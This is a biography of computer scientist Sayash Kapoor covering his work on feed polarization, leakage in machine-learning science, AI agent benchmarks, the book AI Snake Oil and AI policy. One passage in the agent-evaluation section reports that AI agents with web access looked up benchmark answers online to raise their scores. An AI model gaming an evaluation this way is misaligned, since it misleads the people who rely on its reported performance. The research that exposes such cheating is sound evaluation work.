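# Sayash Kapoor: a professional biography

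## Education, first research and engineering at Facebook, 2015 to 2020

Sayash Kapoor is a computer scientist who studies what artificial intelligence (AI) can and cannot do, and how it affects society. As of December 2026, he is an incoming assistant professor at the School of Information of the University of California, Berkeley, and a founder of STABL, a non-profit that researches how societies adapt to advanced AI. His Princeton University *Bio* page lists both posts. He completed his doctorate in computer science at Princeton, where he and his supervisor, Arvind Narayanan, wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* and the essay "AI as Normal Technology".

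### Kanpur and Lausanne

Kapoor studied computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kanpur from July 2015 to June 2019, earning a Bachelor of Technology. He told the institute's student media body, Vox IITK, in the interview *Tête-à-Tête With Sayash Kapoor* that he worked in his first summer with Purushottam Kar, a professor who had just joined the faculty, and then did a two-semester undergraduate project under him. They studied how a learning algorithm can still work as intended when some of its data is corrupt. Kapoor, Kar and a fellow student, Kumar Kshitij Patel, published the result in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2019 as "Corruption-tolerant bandit learning".

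A bandit problem is named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A program repeatedly chooses among several options and receives feedback only on the payoff of the one it chose. News feeds fit this description well because a site can record whether a reader clicks on the article it displayed, but not whether they would have clicked on the articles it left out.

Kapoor spent most of his third year, from August 2017 to May 2018 (Kapoor, 2025, October CV), as an exchange student at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Patel went too. Kapoor told Vox IITK that they decided to go because neither of them had studied outside India. He also said that the project with Kar helped him get research experience at EPFL, and that the top American doctoral programmes have an unspoken rule that applicants should already have a paper or two.

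### The polarization paper

In Lausanne, Kapoor joined L. Elisa Celis, Farnood Salehi and Nisheeth Vishnoi in work on personalized feeds. Celis and Vishnoi had written a short version of the idea for a 2017 workshop, before he joined. In February 2018 the four published a longer version, *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization*, which describes how a feed that learns from clicks becomes one-sided.

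At each step, the system assigns a probability to every article it could show, draws one according to those probabilities, displays it, and records whether the reader clicks. It then raises the probability of articles like the ones that earned clicks. Researchers score such a system by its regret, the gap between the clicks it collected and the clicks it would have collected by showing each reader the best article from the start. To keep regret low, the system has to move probability towards whichever article does best, and in the long run all of a given reader's probability ends up on a single kind of content. Along the way, the system stops collecting evidence that might correct its estimates, because it gets no clicks on articles it has stopped showing. This follows from the mathematics, but Celis and colleagues offered it only as a hypothesis about why commercial feeds skew.

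They considered hiding readers' characteristics from the system, and objected that the feed would then become less relevant to everyone. Their own remedy leaves the learning in place and puts limits on the probabilities:

$$L_G \le \sum_{x \in G} P_t(x \mid r) \le U_G$$

Here $P_t(x \mid r)$ is the probability of showing article $x$ at step $t$ to a reader of type $r$, and $G$ is a group of articles, such as those that lean Republican. The sum is the group's share of the feed, which must stay between a floor $L_G$ and a ceiling $U_G$ at every step and for every type of reader. With a ceiling of 75% on both Republican and Democratic articles, for example, a Republican reader still gets at least 25% Democratic ones. The system can still personalize which articles it shows from each group.

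An example with invented numbers shows how a feed narrows and how a minimum share for each side limits the narrowing. A reader clicks on 60% of the liberal articles she sees and 40% of the conservative ones. The system first shows her 50 of each and counts 30 clicks on the liberal articles and 20 on the conservative ones. It can then get the most clicks, 60 per hundred articles, by showing only liberal ones, so a mild preference produces an entirely liberal feed. If each side must make up at least 20% of the feed, the system gets the most clicks by showing 80 liberal articles and 20 conservative ones, for 48 + 8 = 56 clicks. The minimum reduces clicks by four per hundred articles, which is 20% of the 20-point difference in click rates.

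The same product appears in simulations by Celis and colleagues. They gave a simulated reader two groups of four articles and set the reward rates 0.1 lower for the less favoured group. Over 1,000 rounds, repeated 100 times, their algorithms earned less reward per round than an unlimited system, by about a tenth of the floor. Limits therefore reduce reward only a little when a reader slightly prefers one side, but much more when she has no interest in the other.

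A second test in the same preprint used data from 24 paid volunteers who had read and rated news articles over four weeks. After cleaning, the data covered 21 readers and seven subject categories, from science to sports. Celis and colleagues assumed that a reader gets nothing from a category he never looked at. Under the tightest limits, their algorithms hardly beat a method that picks articles at random within the limits, but under moderate limits they did clearly better.

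Speed was the other practical concern, since a feed has to respond while the reader scrolls. The faster of the two algorithms keeps a running average of each article's reward. It usually chooses the most rewarding mix the limits allow, but occasionally draws from a fixed permissible mix to keep learning about every article. With 81 articles and 2,000 rounds, it took 3.9 seconds, compared with 187.7 seconds for the other algorithm.

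The paper's 2018 preprint is largely about discrimination, such as a system showing only minimum-wage jobs to disadvantaged groups. The final version, *Controlling Polarization in Personalization* (Celis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2019), puts echo chambers first and lets the user set the limits. It also uses different data, namely a curated set of conservative and liberal news articles and MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. Kapoor and his co-authors presented it in Atlanta in January 2019 at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, now FAccT, where it won a best paper award. Ben Green and Yiling Chen's study of risk assessments also won an award at the conference (Harvard EconCS Group, 2019).

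Kapoor was also first author of a companion piece that presented a working news search engine. *Balanced News Using Constrained Bandit-based Personalization* (Kapoor, Keswani and colleagues, 2018) showed an ordinary feed next to a balanced one. The system took each article's political lean from AllSides, a service that rates media bias, and started every new user with the most popular articles. By default, each political side got at least 20% of the balanced feed, and the user's clicks decided the other 60%. In the paper's example, a new user clicks on five liberal articles in a row. The ordinary feed can then become entirely liberal, while the balanced one stops at 80%.

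Users could adjust the limits with a slider, which is the scheme's weak point because a reader who wants a one-sided feed can choose one. If the platform fixes the limits instead, a company or its regulator decides the political mix of other people's news. Kapoor and colleagues left the matter open, writing that asking users may not always be feasible or desirable. The limits also govern only what appears in the feed, and simulated clicks can't show whether a liberal who sees more conservative headlines becomes less polarized.

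### Facebook

Between Lausanne and his final year in Kanpur, Kapoor interned at Facebook from May to August 2018, building machine-learning models to detect and remove child sexual abuse material. He also had a research opportunity that summer, but he told Vox IITK that he had never worked in industry and wanted to see what it was like. Facebook offered him a permanent job afterwards. He spent part of his final year on a start-up, with the job offer as a fallback, but the start-up failed. His May 2025 CV also lists first place in an IIT Kanpur start-up contest in September 2018 (Kapoor, 2025).

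Kapoor joined Facebook in London in July 2019 as a software engineer in Integrity, the part of the company that deals with harmful content and abuse. In his CV, he mentions models to combat Covid-19 misinformation and sexual images shared without the subject's consent, on both Facebook and Instagram. In the interview, he left out the images and described a self-harm prevention team, which used machine learning to identify people likely to hurt themselves and then alerted suicide helplines. The pandemic began six or seven months after he arrived, and he went on to lead a team working on Covid-19 misinformation until he left in December 2020.

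The usual tool for this kind of work is a classifier, a program that assigns an item, such as a post or a photograph, to a category. Engineers build one from training data, a set of examples that people have already labelled as breaking a rule or not. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. The engineers then run the model on test data, a separate set of labelled examples not used in training, and count its mistakes. The two sets are kept separate because a model can do very well on its training data by memorizing it, even if it classifies new examples poorly.

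A good result on test data holds only as long as new posts resemble the old ones. Covid-19 misinformation was a hard case because no post from 2018 contained a false claim about the disease, and rumours could change from one month to the next. Older labelled examples were therefore a poor guide to new posts.

A classifier can flag a harmless post (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative). Most classifiers give each post a score, and engineers choose the score above which the system acts. Lowering that threshold catches more harmful posts but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it has the opposite effect.

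The trade-off is worse than it sounds because harmful posts are rare. In another invented example, 1,000 of a million posts break a rule, and a classifier catches 90% of the bad posts and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It finds 900 bad posts and misses 100. It also flags 9,990 innocent posts, so about eleven of every twelve posts it flags are fine. Its overall accuracy is 99%. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate but useless, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of a moderation system.

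How to weigh missed cases against false alarms depends on what the classifier is looking for. A missed abuse image stays in circulation and continues to harm the victim, but a false alarm can implicate an innocent person in a serious crime. Intimate images may be impossible to classify from the picture alone, because the violation lies in the lack of consent. A self-harm model can leave someone in danger without help, or send strangers to people who are in no danger if it flags too freely. During a pandemic, a false positive may remove correct medical advice. Kapoor gives no error rates or thresholds for the Facebook models in either account, so readers can't judge how well they worked.

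### Columbia, and the return to research

Three biographies mention work at Columbia University, but it is unclear what work they refer to. The Berkman Klein Center's *Sayash Kapoor* page, at Harvard, lists Columbia with Facebook and EPFL among the places where he had worked on AI, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Sayash Kapoor* page has the same wording. A conference profile, AI Engineer's *Sayash Kapoor*, puts the Columbia work before his doctorate. However, Kapoor lists only Facebook in the work experience section of his CV. He later wrote essays for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which is at Columbia, and contributed to a paper from a Columbia meeting on open AI, but he did both during his doctorate.

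His reasons for returning to university are better documented, although he gave them mostly as reasons for having taken the Facebook job. He described the job to Vox IITK as a break from academia. Doctoral programmes pay badly, so he wanted some savings before starting one, and he wanted to know what he would be turning down if he chose research. He said he had joined "well aware" that he did not share many of Facebook's incentives, and had picked teams whose work was closer to his values. He did not describe any particular event that made him leave.

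He has since recommended that anyone who wants a research career spend a year or two in industry first, as he did, partly because this gives their existing papers time to become known. Those without accepted papers gain time to revise and resubmit, which he considers important because he regards conference acceptance as something of a coin toss.

The job also changed how he thought about regulation. When he joined, Facebook was still making changes to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. He watched a company with billions of dollars scramble to satisfy a request from one regulator in one country, and concluded that regulation "can go a long way" even if it cannot fix everything that large technology companies do. He said he had tried to apply that lesson in his work at Princeton, where he began his doctorate in January 2021, a month after leaving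 Facebook.

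## Doctoral research at Princeton, 2021 to 2026

Kapoor did his doctorate at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), where computer scientists and social scientists study how digital technologies affect public life. His adviser, Arvind Narayanan, is a professor of computer science and was directing the centre when *PU Professor and His Graduate Student Join List of Most Influential People* (Gilpin, 2023) appeared. Most of Kapoor's doctoral papers deal with evaluation, the tests that researchers and companies use to decide how well an AI system works. Princeton University's list of his publications also includes exceptions, such as a 2022 study he wrote with four colleagues on how labour organizers in the American technology industry protect their privacy.

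His first project grew out of Limits to Prediction, a graduate seminar that Narayanan taught with the sociologist Matthew Salganik in autumn 2020. Kapoor and Narayanan write on their Princeton project page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, that Kapoor took the course. He was still working for Facebook at the time, according to the dates in his CV.

### The civil-war papers

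Political scientists had long used logistic regression to study why civil wars begin. The method weights each factor, such as national income, then adds them up and turns the total into a probability. From 2016, several papers in leading journals reported that more complex models did far better. One such model was the random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of simple questions about the data.

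The usual measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen case of war a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case of peace. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Some of the new models scored above 0.9. In an undated research statement, *Developing rigorous AI evaluation for trustworthy science and policy*, Kapoor calls that "suspiciously high", given how hard it is to predict the future.

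He and Narayanan searched for papers on the subject published between January 2016 and May 2021. Of the 124 they found, 15 predicted civil war and tested the model on separate data, and 12 of those came with complete code and data. They checked the code of all 12 and found errors in four, the only four whose authors had claimed that complex models beat logistic regression. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) traced the errors in all four to leakage, in which a model gets information it should not have, which inflates its measured accuracy.

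In a hypothetical example, a complex model gets 70% of new cases right. Researchers test it on 100 cases, not knowing that 40 of them duplicate cases in the training data. The model has memorized those 40 and gets them all right. It also gets 42 of the other 60 right, or 70%, so it scores 82%. A simpler model is just as good on new cases but can't memorize individual ones, so it scores about 70%. The researchers then wrongly report that the complex model is 12 points better. Kapoor and Narayanan explain the civil-war results in a similar way. Leakage affected logistic regression too, but complex models fit spurious patterns more easily.

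The leak in the earliest of the four papers, which David Muchlinski and three co-authors published in 2016, was harder to see than a duplicate. More than 95% of the values in their test data were missing, and 70 of their 90 variables had no test values at all. They filled the gaps with a program that estimates missing values from those present, and they ran it on the training and test data together. The program also used the outcome column, which recorded whether each test case was a war, so it filled in different values for peaceful cases than for wars in variables such as agricultural exports as a share of the economy. A random forest can learn that peace goes with a narrow band of values, but logistic regression can't, because it has to treat a rising value as either raising the risk throughout or lowering it throughout.

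Kapoor and Narayanan checked this explanation with a simulation. They generated 2,000 artificial cases, half of them wars, with a single noisy predictor. Then they deleted some of the predictor's values, filled them in by the same method and measured the accuracy of a random forest. The more data they deleted, the more accurate the model appeared.

Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) repeated the error by reusing the filled-in dataset from Muchlinski's group, Wang in a comment criticizing that group's paper. The fourth paper, by Aaron Kaufman and two co-authors, had a different fault, because some of its variables were stand-ins for civil war itself. The table gives the AUC scores for the three papers that used the faulty data.

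| Paper | Best complex model, reported | Best complex model, corrected | Best logistic regression, reported | Best logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The corrected figures show that the claimed advantage had no support, but they don't reliably measure how predictable civil war is. Kapoor and Narayanan fixed the leak and otherwise kept as close as possible to the original methods. For instance, they kept a test set that was missing 95% of its values, though they warned that they did not endorse using it. Small samples also made predictability hard to judge. A paper by Blair and Sambanis, which had no leak, reported an AUC of 0.85 on test data with only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval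 of 0.66 to 0.95, so the model could be anywhere from mediocre to excellent.

Muchlinski's group had already answered two critiques in 2019 and released revised code. Kapoor and Narayanan worked from that code and found the same error in it, which neither earlier critic had noticed. In their acknowledgements they thank Blair, Kaufman, Muchlinski and Wang for "quick and helpful responses" to drafts, but don't report whether any of them accepted the corrections. On the project page they write that a failure of this kind shows that the evidence for a claim falls short but doesn't prove the claim wrong, and that they don't regard it as a sign of carelessness. Narayanan admits there to several such failures in his own work.

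The study drew comment before the 2022 preprint. *What is a claim in ML-oriented research*, a 2021 post on a statistics blog, compared leakage with the problems psychologists try to prevent by registering their analysis plans in advance. Psychologists worry that researchers adjust their decisions to suit the data, whereas leakage can seem to involve less human choice.

### Leakage in other fields

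Kapoor and Narayanan then collected reviews in which researchers had found errors in their own fields, and sorted the leaks into eight types. Four come from mixing training and test data. Researchers may have no test set, process the two sets together as Muchlinski's group did, use the test data when choosing the model's variables, or leave duplicates in both sets. Another type occurs when a model uses a variable it should not have access to. One study predicted high blood pressure from records that showed whether patients were taking drugs for it.

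In the other cases, the test data don't represent what the researchers are making claims about. They may be older than the training data, come from the same patients, or leave out difficult cases, as when an autism study excluded borderline diagnoses. Earlier writers had not counted such biased samples as leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) defend the wider definition in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, arguing that biased samples have the same cause and effect as other leakage. The wider definition makes the total larger than a narrow one would.

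In the July 2022 preprint, they counted 329 affected papers in 17 fields. In the version that the journal *Patterns* published in August 2023, they counted 294, still in 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list on their project page had reached 648 papers in 30 fields, though some entries had shrunk. For example, the preprint included all 62 papers in a review of Covid-19 imaging research, while the 2024 list includes only 16. The largest entry is in law, where a review found problems in 156 of 171 papers.

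These figures show that leakage occurs in many fields, but not what share of all studies it affects, because Kapoor and Narayanan added up existing reviews rather than sampling the literature. They describe the total as a lower bound, since most reviewers read only the papers and did not check the code. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, a June 2024 post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they suggested that a count of about 650 was "a vast underestimate". They also suspected that medical fields dominate the list because medical researchers put more effort into checking published work. Lyon (2024) wrote in a Princeton news article of thousands of erroneous papers, several times the number the list supports.

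In July 2022 Kapoor gave the opening talk at a Princeton workshop on the problem, for which more than 1,700 people registered. By then he and Narayanan were proposing a remedy called a model info sheet, a set of questions (21 in the 2023 version) that ask researchers to explain why their test data are separate, why each variable is legitimate and why the test cases represent the ones they care about. The sheet would have exposed every error in the four civil-war papers, none of which was visible from the papers' text. But researchers can fill it in wrongly, and nobody can check their answers without the code and data.

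REFORMS, a broader checklist, covers a whole study from its aims to its reporting. Kapoor and Narayanan led the 19 researchers who wrote it, from computer science, mathematics, the social sciences and biomedicine. *Science Advances* published it in 2024 with 32 recommended practices. The form itself, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues' *Checklist for reporting ML-based science*, starts with a question about which population the scientific claim covers. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, published in AI Snake Oil in August 2023, points to a cancer paper in *Nature* that was cited over 600 times before anyone found leakage in it.

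### Cost and shortcuts in AI agents

In 2024 Kapoor turned to AI agents, systems that use a language model to take a series of actions with limited human supervision. Developers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and leaderboards rank the results. In an April post, he and Narayanan argued that these rankings were no longer useful. In July they announced "AI Agents That Matter", a paper with Benedikt Stroebl, Zachary Siegel and Nitya Nadgir. AI as Normal Technology's *AI evaluation* lists both.

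Kapoor and Narayanan also objected that leaderboards ignored cost. Suppose that one agent solves 80% of tasks at $1 each and another solves 81% at $100 each. The second ranks higher on accuracy, although few customers would choose it. Kapoor and Narayanan proposed a Pareto curve instead, which plots accuracy against cost and leaves out any agent that is both less accurate and more expensive than another. A third agent that solved 78% of tasks at $5 each would be left out, but the first two would stay, and a buyer could see that the last percentage point costs another $99 per task.

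An agent can also score well by cheating. In his research statement, Kapoor reports that agents with web access often searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, and looked up the answers. This is close to the leakage he had found in science, except that the agent retrieves the information itself. The final score doesn't show whether an agent cheated, so someone has to examine the logs of its actions, which can run to millions of lines.

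Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan examined another way to raise scores, letting a model retry a problem until its answer passes an automatic check. In programming the check is usually a set of tests, and a wrong program sometimes passes. In an invented example, a model always solves 100 of 200 problems. It never solves the other 100, but each attempt at one has a 10% chance of passing the tests anyway. After one attempt at each problem, it has submitted 100 right answers and about 10 wrong ones. After a second attempt at the problems without a passing answer, it has submitted about 19 wrong ones. More attempts add only wrong answers, so accuracy can't rise above 50% however much computing power the developer buys.

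If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses eight, the model gains 20 points after one attempt and loses 52 after two. Stroebl and his co-authors found the same pattern when they tested the language model Llama 3.1 70B on a set of programming problems. At that ratio of penalty to reward, a single attempt was best. The limit on useful attempts would disappear if the check never passed a wrong answer.

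### CORE-Bench and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The civil-war work had taken a lot of manual checking, and Kapoor wanted to know whether AI agents could do some of it. In 2024 he, Siegel, Nadgir, Stroebl and Narayanan released CORE-Bench, a set of 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science. An agent has to get a paper's code to run and then answer questions about the results. The team first reproduced every paper by hand to get the right answers.

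On the hardest version of the benchmark, the best agent available at the start scored 7%. The team studied its failures, helped it deal with missing software and added automatic checks on its output, which raised the score to about 20%. Later agents scored above 50%. By 2026 agents had saturated the benchmark, scoring too high for it to distinguish the best from the rest, and Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues presented a workshop paper, "Life After Benchmark Saturation".

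CORE-Bench tests whether running the same code on the same data gives the same result. An agent could get a perfect score and still be unable to catch the civil-war errors. Muchlinski's code contained a leak but still reproduced its high score quite well. In their leakage paper, Kapoor and Narayanan had argued for a stricter standard, under which a finding counts as reproducible only if the analysis is also correct.

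The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) was a larger project, with more than 30 researchers. Before HAL, a small change in test setup could drastically alter an agent's score. HAL runs every agent through the same software, records the cost of each task and keeps the logs. Spreading the work over hundreds of virtual machines cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. For their 2025 preprint, Kapoor and his colleagues spent more than $40,000 on over 20,000 runs across nine benchmarks.

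They also compared settings for reasoning effort, which control how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Higher effort lowered accuracy in most cases, though this result covers only models available in 2025, and Kapoor's statement does not include the size of the drop. In the logs, they found failures that the scores did not show, such as agents using the wrong credit card to book a flight.

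### The 2026 agent studies

Benchmarks for web agents usually give the same score to an agent that books the wrong flight and an agent that books nothing, although the first does much more harm. Kapoor's interest in reliability comes from mistakes like the wrong booking. Stephan Rabanser, Kapoor and four co-authors presented a paper on reliability at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. In his research statement, Kapoor set a target of "five nines", or 99.999% reliability, a standard he took from fields such as aerospace. An agent that is right 95% of the time gets 5,000 of 100,000 bookings wrong, while one with five nines gets one wrong. He did not think every use needed this, and expected that having people oversee a 95% reliable agent would be cheaper for many jobs.

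Kapoor and colleagues also presented a workshop paper in 2026 on open-world evaluation, in which researchers test agents outside a fixed benchmark. The approach suits work that has no answer key, such as research. In a 2026 preprint, "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?", Peter Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues presented early evidence from two case studies, which are too few to give a success rate.

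### The Jacobus Fellowship and the Ph.D.

In September 2025 Princeton gave Kapoor a Porter Ogden Jacobus Fellowship, its highest honour for graduate students, which pays for the final year of study. It goes to one student in each of four divisions, and Kapoor received it for engineering. Princeton Engineering's *Sayash Kapoor wins Jacobus Fellowship, Princeton's top graduate student honor* gives his dissertation title as "AI's Impact on Science and Society". In that article, Narayanan compared AI to a world in which only manufacturers tested cars, and called Kapoor one of the leading people trying to change this.

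Kapoor used another title for his final public oral, Princeton's thesis defence. Princeton University's *Sayash Kapoor will present his FPO "The Missing Science of AI Evaluation"* (2026) announced it for 21 July, with Narayanan, Peter Henderson and Brandon Stewart as examiners. He had already given a talk with that title in New York in February, according to NYU's *The Missing Science of AI Evaluation* (2026). Princeton's announcement covers the work on leakage, REFORMS, agents and repeated attempts, and his policy research on open models, but does not give the dissertation's title.

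Kapoor finished a little later than planned. In his October 2025 CV he expected the degree in June 2026, but in July 2026 he still described himself on his home page as a Ph.D. candidate. His undated Princeton biography page lists the doctorate as complete.

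## AI Snake Oil, policy work and the TIME100 AI list, 2022 to 2024

Narayanan used the phrase "AI snake oil" before he worked with Kapoor, in a 2019 talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) called "How to recognize AI snake oil". He sorted AI from legitimate to dubious in the talk, according to The Markup's *Decoding the Hype About AI* (2023). The talk spread on Twitter, and people downloaded the slides tens of thousands of times (Raconteur's *Generative AI regulation is important for its progress*). Narayanan decided to expand the talk into a book and took on Kapoor as co-author.

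Kapoor had public argument in mind when he chose his adviser, and he asked every candidate what they would do if a technology company sued them. Narayanan answered that he would be glad of the threat, because it would mean his research was having an impact. The New Republic recounted the exchange in *AI Scams Are the Point*, its review of the book.

In 2022 the two launched a newsletter, also called AI Snake Oil and later renamed AI as Normal Technology. They used it to examine claims about AI while people were still arguing about them. When a study went viral in July 2023 as evidence that ChatGPT was getting "dumber", they quickly explained that readers had grossly oversimplified its findings, according to Semafor's *The Princeton researchers calling out AI snake oil*. The newsletter had 13,000 readers by September 2023 (Rouse, 2023) and more than 65,000 subscribers two years later.

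In September 2023 *TIME* magazine named Narayanan and Kapoor to its first TIME100 AI list, of the 100 most influential people in the field. They shared one entry in the "thinkers" section (American Kahani). On the newsletter's "About" page, they write that the listing recognized their work there. Kapoor told Gilpin that few people have both the ability and a reason to criticize AI, and that speaking about its harms would be much harder from inside a company. He also called AI "super useful", and both men suggested that it had done society more good than harm.

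### The case against predictive AI

Princeton University Press published Narayanan and Kapoor's book, *AI Snake Oil*, on 24 September 2024. It begins with an imaginary world whose people have only the word "vehicle" for cars, bikes and spacecraft. They argue furiously over whether vehicles are good for the environment, without noticing that one side means bikes and the other means trucks. The term "AI" causes the same confusion, so the book separates predictive AI, which forecasts events or people's behaviour, from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Narayanan told Semafor that companies exaggerate what generative AI can do, but that most of the products that don't work at all are predictive.

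Kapoor had already set out the academic case in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), a paper on which he and Angelina Wang were equal first authors. They and their colleagues coined the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, when someone uses that prediction to make a decision about the individual. A college that selects applicants by their predicted first-year grades fits this definition. A college that admits everyone above a certain test score doesn't, and neither does one that trains a model to imitate its admissions officers.

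The team went through 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and chose eight with serious consequences. One was ImpactPro, software from the health company Optum that helps decide which patients enter a program for people at high medical risk. The aim is to find those who need the most care, but ImpactPro predicts what each patient will cost. If two patients are equally ill but one can't easily get to a doctor, her bills might be $3,000 while the other's are $8,000. A model that predicts both bills perfectly will still rank her as less needy. ImpactPro underestimated the needs of Black patients, who faced more barriers to care and so cost less on average.

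Better predictions would not fix this, because the model predicts the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues call this a mismatch between target and construct, one of seven objections in the paper. Another is that a correct prediction may not help anyone decide what to do. A model may rightly flag a student as likely to drop out, but extra tutoring won't help if she is leaving because her family is moving to another city. The decision can also change the outcome, as when a judge sets higher bail for a risky defendant and this makes him more likely to reoffend.

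Training data can also mislead a model. One hospital model predicted a lower risk of readmission for patients with asthma because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. Some outcomes are hard to predict from any data. COMPAS, which American courts use to assess defendants before trial, had access to 137 pieces of information about each person, but a simple formula using two did about as well.

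The objection about fairness is mathematical. Suppose a tool flags likely reoffenders in two groups of 1,000 defendants, where 500 people in group A and 200 in group B will reoffend. In both groups, it catches 80% of reoffenders, and 80% of its flags are correct. In group A, it makes 400 correct flags and 100 wrong ones, so it flags 20% of the 500 people who would not reoffend. In group B, it makes 160 correct flags and 40 wrong ones, so it flags 5% of the 800 who would not reoffend. The tool is equally accurate for both groups by two reasonable measures, but people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged if they are in group A. An imperfect tool can't equalize all three rates when the groups reoffend at different rates.

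The last two objections concern the people being judged. These people need explanations and appeals, which take up the staff time that automation was meant to save. They also learn to game the system, for example by filling a CV with words from the job advertisement. Wang and colleagues concluded that anyone who wants to deploy such a system should first have to justify it, and they wrote 27 questions for developers to answer. In their 2023 draft they called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", but in the abstract of the 2024 journal version they say instead that its problems "cause it to fail on its own terms".

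They found at least partial evidence for all seven objections in all eight systems. The evidence is concrete for most objections to COMPAS but only partial or circumstantial for every objection to Velogica, a life-insurance tool. They blame this unevenness largely on companies that disclose little. The eight also include Facebook's system for predicting suicide risk, the kind of work Kapoor had described doing in London.

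Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, thinks the authors should have compared predictive AI with human decision-makers. In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, he points out that someone has to decide who gets parole or an intensive-care bed, and that human judges are biased and inconsistent too. He cites the same health-care algorithm in support. Researchers found its bias, reformulated it and effectively removed the problem, which is much harder to do with a biased person.

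This objection is strong because the seven criticisms test each system against its developer's promises, not against the performance of the people it replaces. But much of Inzlicht's evidence supports simple scoring rules, such as giving grades a 25% weight in graduate admissions. Wang and colleagues accept that such formulas can match machine learning, and their definition excludes rules that people write by hand. Inzlicht also mocks drawing parolees' names from a hat. Wang and colleagues propose lotteries only among applicants who meet a minimum standard, and warn that lotteries may not suit decisions such as bail.

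### Reception of the book

*Nature* put *AI Snake Oil* on its list of the ten best books of 2024, and Publishers Weekly called it "a capable examination of AI's limitations". The New Republic's reviewer was more critical, finding the technical explanations clear but objecting that the book has too little about who controls AI and what they want it for. In the book's history of neural networks, research rises and falls with hype. The reviewer pointed out that the US Navy paid for the first Perceptron machine, an early neural network, in 1958, and that the Central Intelligence Agency then used it to look for military targets.

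The omission affects the book's remedies. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "broken AI is very appealing to broken institutions", such as a personnel department with hundreds of applications for each job, so they want to reduce demand by repairing the institutions. The New Republic's reviewer replies that a police force or border agency may be working as intended and want AI for surveillance and control, whether or not its predictions are accurate. Showing that a product doesn't work does little to deter such a buyer, but it can still help a defendant's lawyer or a legislator who has to approve the budget.

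Some of the book's judgments on generative AI have aged badly. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that chatbots imitate patterns in text, so nobody can stop them from producing false statements. Publishers Weekly took them to suggest that this undercut any hoped-for gains in efficiency. Models still make mistakes, but they now do a great deal of useful work, especially in programming, where they can run the code and correct it. One example is the agents that saturated Kapoor's own benchmark, CORE-Bench. Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype* also quotes the book as saying that ChatGPT has "no source of truth during training". Developers have since trained models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, which gives the models a source of truth in those subjects.

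### Open models, outside testing and transparency

Kapoor's policy work in these years was mostly about generative AI. One dispute was over open-weight models, whose developers publish the learned parameters so that anyone can run or change them. A developer can't recall the parameters once people have copied them, and some policymakers wanted to restrict their release. In the 2024 paper "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and 23 co-authors proposed judging such models by their marginal risk. This is the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools, such as a search engine or a closed model, after allowing for existing defences.

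Disinformation illustrates the test. A propagandist needs false stories and an audience, and an open model makes only the stories cheaper. If a campaign spends $1,000 on writing and $9,000 on reaching people, getting the writing for free cuts its costs by a tenth. Kapoor made a similar point to Semafor about a fake photograph of a bombing at the Pentagon. The image was shoddy, with fences blending into each other, and he attributed its success to the verified Twitter account that spread it.

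The same test can count against open models. Kapoor considered sexual deepfakes a more serious problem than disinformation, because a fake image can devastate its victim without reaching a large audience. Image generators remove most of the skill and time that such forgeries once took, so their marginal risk is high. The test's result also depends on the starting point. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass while the total risk keeps growing.

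Outsiders need access to models to measure any of this. Companies' terms of service often ban the prompts researchers would use to test whether a model will help with something harmful, and researchers who try them can lose their accounts or be sued. In "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" (2024), Shayne Longpre, Kapoor and 21 co-authors asked companies to commit not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and report flaws responsibly, or suspend their accounts. More than 350 researchers and members of civil society signed an open letter in support (Kapoor). It is hard to tell a researcher from a criminal who types the same prompt, so the paper proposed letting independent bodies such as universities vet researchers.

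Kapoor and Narayanan also took the proposal to the New Jersey Assembly. In 2024 they testified to its Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on safe harbor and protections for whistleblowers at generative AI companies, and separately on reducing harm from deepfakes.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani, Kapoor and five colleagues released in October 2023, rated ten developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about how a company built its model, what the model could do and how people used it. Meta scored highest, with 54 points. EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models, objected that the index confused transparency with running a commercial product. Many questions were about matters such as how a company enforces its usage policy, so a research group that published its data, code and model could still lose points because it had no service to report on.

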